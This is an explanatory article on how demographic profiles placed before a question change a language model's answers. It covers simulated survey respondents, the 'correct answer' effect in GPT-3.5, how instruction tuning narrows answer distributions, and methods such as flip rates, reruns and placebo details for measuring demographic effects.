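# How demographic details placed before a question affect a language model's answer

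## Demographic details in a prompt and two standards for judging the answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces text to follow it, such as the answer to a question. Prompts often contain demographic details like age, sex, race, religion or political party. A market researcher who wants to know what 50-year-old Christian women think of a product may instruct the model to answer as one. A 50-year-old Christian woman may mention the same details about herself when she asks about her pension. In both cases, a *profile*, or set of demographic details, precedes the question and may change the answer. Whether a change is welcome depends on whom the profile describes and what kind of question follows.

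### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, "A" or "B", and the probabilities of the letters are the model's *answer distribution*. If someone runs the same prompt a hundred times, they will get A and B in roughly those proportions.

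A setting known as temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the front-runner. If $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the softmax formula gives the probability of that option:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose option A scores one point higher than option B. At a temperature of 1, the model picks A in 73% of runs and B in 27%. Halving the temperature changes the split to 88% and 12%, and doubling it gives 62% and 38%. Close to zero, the model picks A in every run, even if A led by only 51% to 49% at a temperature of 1. A hundred identical answers can therefore come from a lopsided distribution or from a low temperature, so a study that doesn't report the temperature is hard to interpret. Some newer models no longer let users set it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling parameters as removed, and users in a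 forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, report the same of several OpenAI models.

Researchers can estimate a model's answer distribution by running the same prompt repeatedly, reading the token probabilities where the company exposes them, or prompting the model to give a percentage for each option.

Training shapes the distribution too. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* is the same model after further training to follow instructions, and chatbots are of this kind. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 13 such pairs on questions from 20 datasets of human answers. Their score starts from the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With $P$ for the human answers, $Q$ for the model's and $U$ for an even spread over the options, its simplest form is:

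$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match earns 100 and an even spread earns 0. If people split 60 to 40 and the model splits 88 to 12, the model is 0.28 away from them while the even spread is only 0.10 away. The score is −180, although the model has picked the majority's option. (The published scores divide by an average over each dataset, which tames such extremes.)

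Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions tuning lowered the score. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the original training rewards covering everything people write, while the later training rewards settling on one highly rated answer. The comparison is imperfect because they read token probabilities from the base models but used percentages stated by the tuned ones. The highest overall score still came from an instruction-tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. All 45 models in the study are now far less capable than the best available.

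### One question, three prompts

In work for the polling firm Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared people's answers with a model's on a question about local zoning rules. Slightly reworded, that question can go to a model in three ways:

- No profile: "Would you rather loosen local zoning rules to allow more homes, or keep the rules as they are?"
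- Respondent framing: "Answer as a 50-year-old Christian woman. Would you rather loosen local zoning rules to allow more homes, or keep the rules as they are?"
- Asker framing: "I am a 50-year-old Christian woman. Would you rather loosen local zoning rules to allow more homes, or keep the rules as they are?"

A prompt without a demographic profile doesn't specify whose opinion the model should give. A base model will continue with whatever tends to follow such a question in its training text. A chatbot may pick the option its later training favoured, or set out the arguments without choosing a side.

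In *respondent framing*, the model has to predict how other people would answer. No single reply is correct, because 50-year-old Christian women disagree about zoning, so the model should predict how their answers are distributed. In *asker framing*, the woman is asking the question herself and wants the model's choice. The details she gives about herself may or may not be relevant. A model that guesses her opinion instead has answered a different question.

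The two framings differ in whether the model answers as the person in the profile or replies to that person, and grammar alone does not show which one applies. A prompt that begins "I am a 50-year-old Christian woman" may come from a user describing herself, but it can also open a first-person statement that the model continues in the same voice. The details then describe the respondent.

Respondent framing also varies. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning the role: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a scripted interview in which the respondent has already stated her sex and race. Researchers combine these with different ways of conveying the details, sometimes using only a name such as Ms. Garcia.

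### What the answer should do

Most factual questions have the same answer no matter who asks. The asker's religion does not change the boiling point of water, and their race does not change the case for paying off a credit card before investing. So the usual standard for facts and advice is that the answer should stay the same when the demographic profile changes.

The exceptions are questions whose correct answer depends on the demographic detail. The US military draft applies only to men, so the answer to "Could I be drafted?" depends on the sex of the person asking. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models treated any difference between groups as a fault. Half of their own 16,000 questions call for a distinction between groups, and the other half call for equal treatment. "Difference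 awareness" is the share of the first half on which the model draws the right distinction. "Contextual awareness" is its ability to draw distinctions only where it should. A model that ignores group membership scores zero on difference awareness, even if it looks fair on the older benchmarks.

Identical answers for different groups are weak evidence that a model has learned nothing about how those groups differ. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), models often fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply. Ten models did better when they had to identify the relevant group difference before deciding.

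People also disagree about how much adjustment they want. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, varied names, parental roles, countries, dialect and style in short messages, and asked people what they expected of automatic reply suggestions. Those who wanted the replies to adapt cited social norms, cultural differences and the courtesy of matching someone's way of writing. Those who wanted them to stay the same often distrusted the software's guesses about who was writing, or saw no need for it to adapt. Asker framing removes some of the guesswork because the user has stated the details, but it does not settle whether those details are relevant.

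A simulated respondent needs a different standard. The answer should change with the profile as much as real people's answers differ on that question, and no more. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men in some population want looser zoning rules. A model that gives 55% under both profiles misses a real difference of ten points. A model that gives 90% for women and 20% for men gets the direction right but makes the difference seven times too large. Both would mislead a researcher, and the second might do more damage because its output looks like a finding. The percentages for each group also have to be right. A model that gives 30% for women and 20% for men reproduces the ten-point difference but understates support in both groups by 30 points.

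Lutz and colleagues apply this standard to survey answers, where they expect variation between groups and require it to follow real differences of opinion. They expect little variation in free-form self-descriptions, arguing that race and sex alone do little to distinguish how actual people describe themselves. So the right amount of change depends on the task, even with respondent framing.

Whether a demographic profile should change a model's answer depends on the task. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu found that GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer to a trolley dilemma whatever the profile. Such consistency is desirable when a question has one correct answer, but it is a defect when the model stands in for a population that disagrees. By contrast, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate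 differences between demographic groups. Any measurement of how much an answer changed therefore needs to be compared with how much it should have changed.

### Where the idea of model respondents came from

The practice of using model answers in place of human ones took shape in 2022. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai re-ran classic experiments on language models, creating different participants by changing only the surname and the title, such as Mr or Ms. The practice takes its vocabulary from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023.

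Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, contained many biases, each belonging to a different kind of person, and that a suitable profile could bring out the matching one. Most discussion at the time treated a language model's bias as a single defect of the whole system. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria for it: readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text; readers should be able to infer key parts of the profile from the answer; the answer should follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content; and the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. They proposed no numerical threshold for any of the four.

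Their method was the *silicon sample*, a set of model answers, each given under a different profile. Write $V$ for a vote and $B$ for a person's background. The overall vote is then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Internet text doesn't come from a representative sample of voters, so a model's implicit $P(B)$ is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. This corrects the mix of people but doesn't change $P(V \mid B)$, the model's answer under a given profile, and the whole method depends on that term.

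In a first test, GPT-3 received profiles based on 2,107 participants in an earlier survey and listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people wrote. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human ones, compared with 33% expected by chance.

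The best-known test concerned presidential votes. Each profile gave up to ten facts in the first person, including race, sex, age, church attendance, ideology and party. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave the Republican and Democratic candidates as the next words after "I voted for", and counted the more likely candidate as the vote.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
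| Republican share, ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Same vote as the matching person, whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same vote, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same vote, independents leaning to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The agreement is impressive for a model that was not tuned for the task and whose training text ended in 2019, before the last of these elections. But the profile included the respondent's party, which is nearly enough to predict how a strong partisan will vote. Among independents, where the prediction depended on the other details, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters the hardest to predict. That is fair, but it does not make the simulated independents more usable.

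A third test gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven interview questions and had it supply the twelfth. Pairs of answers were about as strongly associated as they were in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. But the share of people given each answer was often far from the real share. When the voting options included "someone else", GPT-3 chose it for 52% of the simulated voters, against 8% of the real ones. The earlier vote test had ignored every continuation except the two main candidates. When race was the missing answer, GPT-3 supplied "white" for 97% of people in a sample that was 80% white, and for everyone at a temperature of 0.001. A model can apparently reproduce which attitudes go together while getting wrong how many people hold each.

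Argyle and colleagues claimed that the model's answers matched those of groups, not individuals. They suggested using silicon samples mainly to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human respondents. Running their word-list test on the model cost 29 dollars.

Commercial use has since gone further. The New Statesman (2026) reports that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on trust in doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from people simulated by the start-up Aaru. Gallup is testing the method with another start-up, Simile, which has built model respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter rule out using these respondents for Gallup's published population estimates. Simile already lists the pharmacy chain CVS Health as a client. Deane (2026)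 writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

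## Answers that stay the same under every profile

Simulated respondents are of little use if they all give the same answer. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested whether a language model could replace the participants in psychology experiments. In six of 14 experiments, they had to abandon the planned analysis because nearly every run of the model gave the same answer. They then put demographic profiles before one of the questions, and all 982 runs still gave the same answer. The model is long out of date, but the result is still worth examining because an answer that never changes does not by itself show that the profile had no effect.

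### The "correct answer" effect in GPT-3.5

The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, commonly known as GPT-3.5. The experiments came from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published psychology studies with roughly 7,000 people each. Park and colleagues dropped 14 studies that they could not easily run in plain text or with a single sample, such as those with pictures or comparisons between countries. They ran each of the other 14 on the model about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, asking it to fill in a blank with the letter of its answer. The prompts contained no profile, so runs of the same version of an experiment differed only because the model sampled its tokens at random.

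Eight experiments produced enough variation to analyse. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of them, while the human replications had reproduced four. Even when GPT-3.5 got the direction right, its effect size could be far larger than the human one. In one experiment, people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, although the coat costs more. The people in Many Labs 2 rated the scarf 0.89 points higher, and GPT-3.5 rated it 1.98 points higher, about twice the human gap. But Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the gap by the standard deviation of the answers. Because the model's answers hardly varied, *d* was 9.25 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.78 for people.

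In the other six experiments, at least one central question got the same answer in at least 99% of runs. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered matters of opinion as if they had one right answer. They admit that the 99% threshold is arbitrary. One of these experiments compares the moral values of liberals and conservatives. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and as "moderate" in the other four, so there were no liberals to compare with the conservatives.

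### One trolley question under 384 profiles

Two reviewers of the paper suggested that GPT-3.5's answers might be uniform because the prompts contained no demographic information. Park and colleagues tested this on one question, whether it is morally permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley, killing him but saving five others. Without a profile, GPT-3.5 had answered "impermissible" in all 1,030 runs.

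For each new run, they instructed the model to respond as a person with a random combination of characteristics. They drew from two sexes, six ages between 20 and 70, three religions, four ethnicities and three levels of education, which makes 432 possible profiles. The 982 answers they collected covered 384 of these profiles, and every answer was "impermissible".

People are less united. In Many Labs 2, 83% called the push impermissible and 17% called it permissible. A simulated sample that split the same way would have contained about 167 "permissible" answers. If the model's true rate of "permissible" answers is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 982 runs is

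$$(1-p)^{982}$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the data rule out any higher rate at the 95% level. GPT-3.5 was much less varied than people on this question.

The limit of 0.3% applies to all the profiles taken together. About half the runs would have had a female profile, so the limit for women is nearer 0.6%, and for each religion it is about 0.9%. Each individual profile came up only two or three times on average, and three identical answers are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The follow-up therefore shows that the rate for every broad group was well below 17%, but it provides almost no information about specific profiles, such as 70-year-old Jewish men with advanced degrees.

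The list of characteristics also left out politics, and its religious options were Christianity, Islam and Judaism, with none for people without a religion. The mix of profiles did not match the participants in Many Labs 2, so 167 is a rough benchmark.

The follow-up does answer the reviewers. Adding demographic information did not make the answers to this question vary. Park and colleagues concluded that at least some "correct answers" are insensitive to demographic variation in the prompt, but their result supports this only for the one question they tested.

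### The same questions with the options reversed

In another follow-up, Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options for nine questions with uniform answers. They counted an answer as robust if it still appeared in at least 90% of runs.

| Question | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5, original order | GPT-3.5, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own politics | 39% moderate, 38% liberal, 23% conservative | over 99% conservative | over 99% liberal |
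| A film star's kiss or $50, for certain | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss or of $50 | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| Push a man to save five | 83% impermissible | 100% impermissible | over 99% impermissible |
| Let a supermarket use footage of you in an advert | 54% agree | over 99% agree | 92% agree |
| Travel to another shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% go | 100% go | 100% go |
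| Travel for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% go | 100% go | over 99% go |
| Blame for a harmful side effect, 1 to 7 | 49% chose 7 | 100% chose 7 | 94% chose 7 |
| Praise for a helpful side effect, 1 to 7 | average 2.5 | over 99% chose 7 | 96% chose 1 |

Six of the nine answers held up when the order of the options changed, but two of the others moved from one extreme to the other. When GPT-3.5 was asked for its politics on a seven-point scale, it chose whichever option came last, so it answered "strongly conservative" with one order and "strongly liberal" with the other. Its rating for praise also moved to whichever option came last. Park and colleagues suspect that the model favoured the last option in a long list and the first option in a pair. That would help explain why its preference for a 1% chance of a kiss over the cash dropped to 54% when the cash was listed first.

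The order of a list should not affect anyone's politics, whereas age, religion and education might well affect a moral judgment. Yet GPT-3.5 changed its answer about politics when the list was reversed, and gave the same answer about pushing the man under every profile. But this compares two different questions. The answer about pushing the man also stayed the same when the list was reversed, and Park and colleagues did not test whether a profile would change the answer about politics. A profile of a lifelong campaigner for the Democrats might well have changed the answer "strongly conservative".

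### The modal-answer account

A model can take the profile into account and still give 982 identical answers. Suppose it gives each profile the *modal answer* (the most common one) of the corresponding group. If most members of every group consider the push impermissible, the model gives that answer for every profile, and a human majority of 83% becomes a simulated majority of 100%.

Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the sample and $q_g$ the share of its members who would answer "permissible". The human result is

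$$\sum_g w_g q_g = 0.17$$

A model that always gives each group's most common answer replaces $q_g$ with 1 if it is above one half and with 0 if it is below. The total is then zero unless a majority of some group answers "permissible". Such a group would have to be about three times as likely as people in general to call pushing the man permissible. At most 34% of people could belong to such groups, because more than half of each group would answer "permissible" and only 17% of all people do. The 384 profiles may well include no such group.

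The same thing can happen without a strict rule. Suppose the model knows the right percentages for every group but has become overconfident, so that its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) are $k$ times too large. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to $1/k$, and it turns a probability $p$ into

$$p' = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Suppose 25% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group would answer "permissible". With $k = 5$, the model's probabilities of giving that answer are 0.41% for the first group and 0.0017% for the second. The profile changes the chance of a "permissible" answer 240-fold, but counting answers cannot detect an effect of this kind, because 982 runs would contain only about two such answers, and about one time in eight they would contain none.

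The push was a poor question for the follow-up because its human results were among the most lopsided in the set. The choice between a guaranteed kiss and $50 would have been far more informative. People split 51 to 49 on it, so the majority could easily change from one group to another. A model that ignores the profile would still choose the kiss every time, while one that gives each group's most common answer would choose the kiss for some profiles and the cash for others, perhaps with no variation within each profile.

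Other data could also separate the two explanations. Token probabilities would show whether the chance of "permissible" changes with the profile even when it stays tiny. Researchers could ask the model what percentage of each group would give each answer. If it gives the same percentages for every group, it probably has no relevant knowledge. If the percentages differ in the right way but the individual answers do not, the information gets lost when the model picks one option.

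The modal-answer account doesn't explain every "correct answer". With the options in their original order, GPT-3.5 gave the most common human answer to only four of the nine questions in the table: those about the certain kiss, the push, the advert and the blame. Two of the five mismatches are close to ties among people, but the other three are not. For example, only 32% of people would travel for a discount on an expensive item, but GPT-3.5 chose to in every run. The prompts in these runs had no profile, so the results don't refute the account for prompts that have one, but they show that a model's fixed answer may be one that only a minority of people give.

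Adding up modal answers can badly distort a total. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) built simulated voters from the survey answers of real people in Turkey, leaving out their party preference, and had models predict how each would vote. The largest party's predicted share was 88.0%, while its true share was 42.6%. Özkan points out that supporters of two ideologically distinct parties looked almost the same in the survey, because it did not record what decided their vote, namely their identities and their views of the candidates. If the profile cannot separate the two groups, the best guess for nearly every individual is the larger party, so adding up thousands of these guesses greatly overstates that party's share.

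In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in human data also get different answers from a model given matching profiles. The questions covered political opinions, the looks of websites, and the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The correlations between human and model disagreement were weak or negative, reaching −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites and about −0.30 for Llama 3.2 90B on the Moral Machine. Giving each group's most common answer would weaken a positive correlation, because groups with the same majority would get the same answer, but it wouldn't be expected to produce a negative one. At least part of the problem therefore lies in how the models interpret the profiles.

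### How instruction tuning narrows answers

Park and colleagues suggested that the uniform answers may have come from the original training text, the later training, or filters that OpenAI might have placed around the model. They could not check any of these because OpenAI had not released the details. Researchers have since been able to test the effect of later training on open models that are available in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

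*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 pairs of base and tuned models on choosing one number out of 30. It uses the models' exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from an even spread than its base model. In one base model, the most likely number was 17, with a probability of 17.8%. After tuning, it was 15, with a probability of 99.3%. Lowering the temperature could not have caused this change, because it would have made 17 more likely. Tuning can evidently change which answer is most likely as well as strengthen an existing preference, which is another reason why a model's fixed answer need not be the most common human one.

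In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models explicit targets, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and made 200 separate calls for each target. The table shows the total variation distance between the target and the actual distribution of answers, averaged over five targets. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

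| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good at this either, and the tuned Llama beat its base model on the 70–30 target. But in all three families, the tuned models did worse on average than their base models. OLMo-2's developers released every stage of its training, so the decline can be followed from one stage to the next. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

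To test whether any further training would have the same effect, Jang and colleagues looked at a version of Qwen2.5 that had been trained further on a huge amount of text, mostly without instructions. Its distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's. They also gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model, and the answers moved further from the targets as they added more. This is good evidence that instruction tuning itself causes much of the narrowing, at least in small models.

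Hu and colleagues used human survey data to separate the effects of tuning on their benchmark. They found that better instruction following improved the predictions, while the loss of spread in the answers made them worse.

A model that gives the same answer under every profile may still be able to report how answers vary across the population. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write down the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. They found a similar gap with questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They made the same call 50 times for each of 100 combinations of a profile and a question. In 57 of the 100, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, although the temperature was 1.0. When they pooled the answers of 100 profiles, the average distance from the real survey results was 0.46. When they asked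 once for the percentages in the whole population, without any profile, the average distance fell to 0.22.

The modal-answer account predicts this pattern within a profile, since it expects each simulated person to give a fixed answer, which may differ from one person to the next. The pattern also fits with *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that training often strengthens the effect of profile details on a model's log-odds, though very unevenly. A tuned model can respond more to the profile than its base model does while giving less varied answers.

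Raising the temperature offers limited help. For some targets, GPT-4o's score for its preferred option was 14 points higher than for the next one. By the softmax formula, turning that gap into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

### Moral and psychological questions in newer models

Newer models still show the "correct answer" effect, but less consistently. Whether all runs agree depends heavily on the question, its wording and the temperature. A profile more often changes the strength of a moral judgment than the side the model takes. None of the studies below repeats the test with 432 profiles, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026.

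Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, came closest to repeating the original study. They put the same 14 experiments to GPT-4o and three small open models, again without profiles. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o's answers to five experiments were too uniform to calculate an effect. That number fell to one at 0.5 and zero at 1.0, the temperature at which GPT-3.5's answers to six experiments had been too uniform. Even at 1.0, GPT-4o's answers often varied very little. The scarf-and-coat experiment gave an effect size of 8.69, nearly as extreme as GPT-3.5's 9.25.

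Newer models seem to get the direction of experimental results right more often. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that Cui, Li and Zhou found GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, compared with the 37.5% that Park and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. The experiments were different, so the figures are only loosely comparable. GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original studies had found none. Too little variation in the model's answers would cause both.

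On the trolley dilemma, the wording of the question can affect a model's answer more than its supposed moral position does. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models four versions of the pushing scenario, with 100 runs of each. GPT-4o never endorsed the push. GPT-4o-mini endorsed it in at most 7% of runs when the question was "Should I push?", but in 92% when the question was whether pushing is morally permissible. When the dilemma was whether to divert the trolley with a lever, GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to one unchanged prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, so even a result that is stable within one session may not last.

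Open models from 2026 also give answers with little spread when they have no profile. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measures spread as entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 bits when answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale. On a psychological questionnaire, people scored 2.20 and the model without a profile scored 1.24, with 60% of its answers on the midpoint. Changing the temperature did not prevent this clustering. Adding a simulated person's answers to another questionnaire raised the model's score to 2.01, so some kinds of background information can restore variety. Demographic details may not be enough, since Pew Research Center has also reported cases where nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer.

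Wu and Dreher (2026) ran the most direct recent test of profiles on a moral question, in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged a doctor who had either reported a colleague's fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. Each run included a profile with a person's age, gender and student status. An age difference of almost 16 years changed the average ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. When the doctor reported the fraud to the hospital or to a regulator, all of Gemini's simulated respondents gave the same score for how much a sense of duty had motivated the doctor.

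Wu and Dreher could not say how much the ratings should have changed with age, because the published human data did not include participants' individual details. The right amount may be small. Each respondent gave 28 ratings, and in every batch of 200 respondents at least 151 sets of ratings were different, so the models were not repeating one complete set of answers. They gave uniform answers on particular judgments, as GPT-3.5 had.

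Political profiles have more effect. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models rated how much blame the narrator of a moral dilemma deserved. GPT-4o was most lenient under libertarian-left profiles and harshest under authoritarian-right ones. Differences between groups were mostly in the degree of blame, not its direction. Park and colleagues would have missed such a change because their profiles left out politics and their question allowed only two answers.

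A profile can also affect whether the model answers at all. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports how often models clearly chose one of two options in a trolley-type dilemma. Llama 2 did so in 93% of runs without a profile, 17% with a female profile and 11% with a male one. GPT-4o gave a usable answer in at least 92% of runs under every profile. Anyone who discards the refusals could wrongly conclude that the profile has no effect on Llama 2, because they would miss the drop in how often it answers.

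Some questions seem to produce more uniform answers than others. Özkan used profiles based on 2,414 real survey respondents in Turkey and compared two ways of getting a distribution from the same model. When the model estimated the distribution for the whole population in one call, the most common answer had an average share of 36%. When 40 simulated individuals each chose for themselves, that share averaged 69%. Answers tended to be most concentrated in scenarios where one answer looked sensible or proper, but they could also be concentrated on questions of taste. In one question about food, 96% of the choices went to a single option.

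In Özkan's flight-booking task, 80% of simulated travellers took the cheapest ticket, but the profile still had some influence. Among middle-income travellers, 7% paid for more comfort, compared with 32% of high-income travellers. If the test had offered only a cheap flight and an absurdly expensive one, every traveller might have chosen the cheap one, which would have hidden the effect of income.

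## Telling a demographic effect from an effect of wording

A model may take a demographic profile into account even when changing the profile leaves its answer unchanged. A changed answer can also have several causes. Suppose a model favours looser zoning when it answers as a 50-year-old woman and the existing rules when it answers as a 50-year-old man. The change of sex may have caused the difference, but the model may also have sampled a different token by chance, or it may react to almost any edit of the prompt, including edits with no demographic content. A test that only swaps one profile for another can't distinguish these causes.

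### Measuring how much an answer changed

The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose answer changes when one thing in the prompt changes. If $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$ under the original prompt and $b_i$ is the answer under the edited one, the flip rate over $N$ questions is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

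Total variation distance, used earlier to compare a model's answers with people's, can also compare a model's answer distributions under two prompts:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

With only two options, this is the change in the probability of either one.

The two measures can give different results. If a new profile lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the distance is 0.10, but a researcher who records only the most likely answer will see no flip. If the model is split 50–50 under both profiles, the distance is zero, but single runs of the two prompts will give different answers half the time on average. Estimated distances also vary by chance. With 100 runs of each prompt, the estimated distance between two prompts that both produce a 50–50 split will be about 0.06 on average.

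Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out exactly how chance enters the flip rate for yes-or-no decisions. If the model says "yes" with probability $p$ under one profile and $q$ under another, the expected flip rate between single runs is

$$F = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (q-p)^2$$

The first two terms add up to the average of the two rerun rates, which are the flip rates from running each prompt twice unchanged. The profile's effect enters only as a square. Suppose the new profile raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 60%. Rerunning the original prompt and switching to the new profile each flip 50% of answers. These rates are equal despite the ten-point effect, so a flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is not evidence that the profile has no effect.

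Counting flips in each direction avoids much of this problem. If the profile makes no difference, a change from "no" to "yes" is as likely as a change from "yes" to "no", and McNemar's test checks whether the observed split is too uneven to be explained by chance. The test needs only one run per prompt if there are enough questions, but it can miss effects that push different questions in opposite directions and cancel out.

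### The comparisons a sound test needs

Four comparisons help to separate the demographic content of a profile from everything else that changes along with it.

| Comparison | What the researcher changes | What a changed answer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Chance in drawing tokens |
| Rewording | The phrasing, with the same profile | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Reordering | The order of the details or the answer options | Sensitivity to position |
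| Placebo detail | A detail that should not matter to the question | Sensitivity to added text of any kind |

How often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is rerun varies widely between models and between questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues had six models make a series of decisions about sixteen invented patients, and repeated the process up to ten times without changing anything. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the model they studied most, decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Across the six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

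Setting the temperature to zero does not always stop a model from giving different answers to the same prompt. It did so for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed through a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Servers process many requests together, and the makeup of each batch can slightly alter the arithmetic behind the token scores. Researchers therefore have to measure how often answers change between identical runs, using the same system and settings as in their main test.

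The other comparisons are still needed even when answers rarely change between reruns. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several cues that reveal the asker's identity, and reports that GPT-5.2's answers varied 5 to 18 times as much between cues as between reruns.

Order can greatly affect a model's answers. Reversing the answer options changed GPT-3.5's answers from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and some recent models are also sensitive to the order of the options. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found that swapping two answer options in questions about social class changed one model's choice in none of the questions, gpt-oss-20B's in 4% and Qwen3.5-9B's in 56%. With reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3.5-9B's figure fell to 21%. Kennedy, Shor and Austin found that changing the order of the details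 within a profile can move a *topline*, the survey result for the whole population, by ten percentage points or more.

A placebo detail should resemble the demographic one in length, form and position. If the profile gives the respondent's religion in a short phrase, the placebo could give a house number in an equally short one. A long, odd placebo might change the answer more than the religion does, and so hide a real effect.

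### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions under the profile of a 50-year-old Christian woman. These numbers are invented for illustration:

- When the researcher reruns the same prompts, 12 answers change.
- When the researcher adds that she lives at number 14, 16 answers change.
- When the researcher changes the profile to a 25-year-old man with no religion, 18 answers change.

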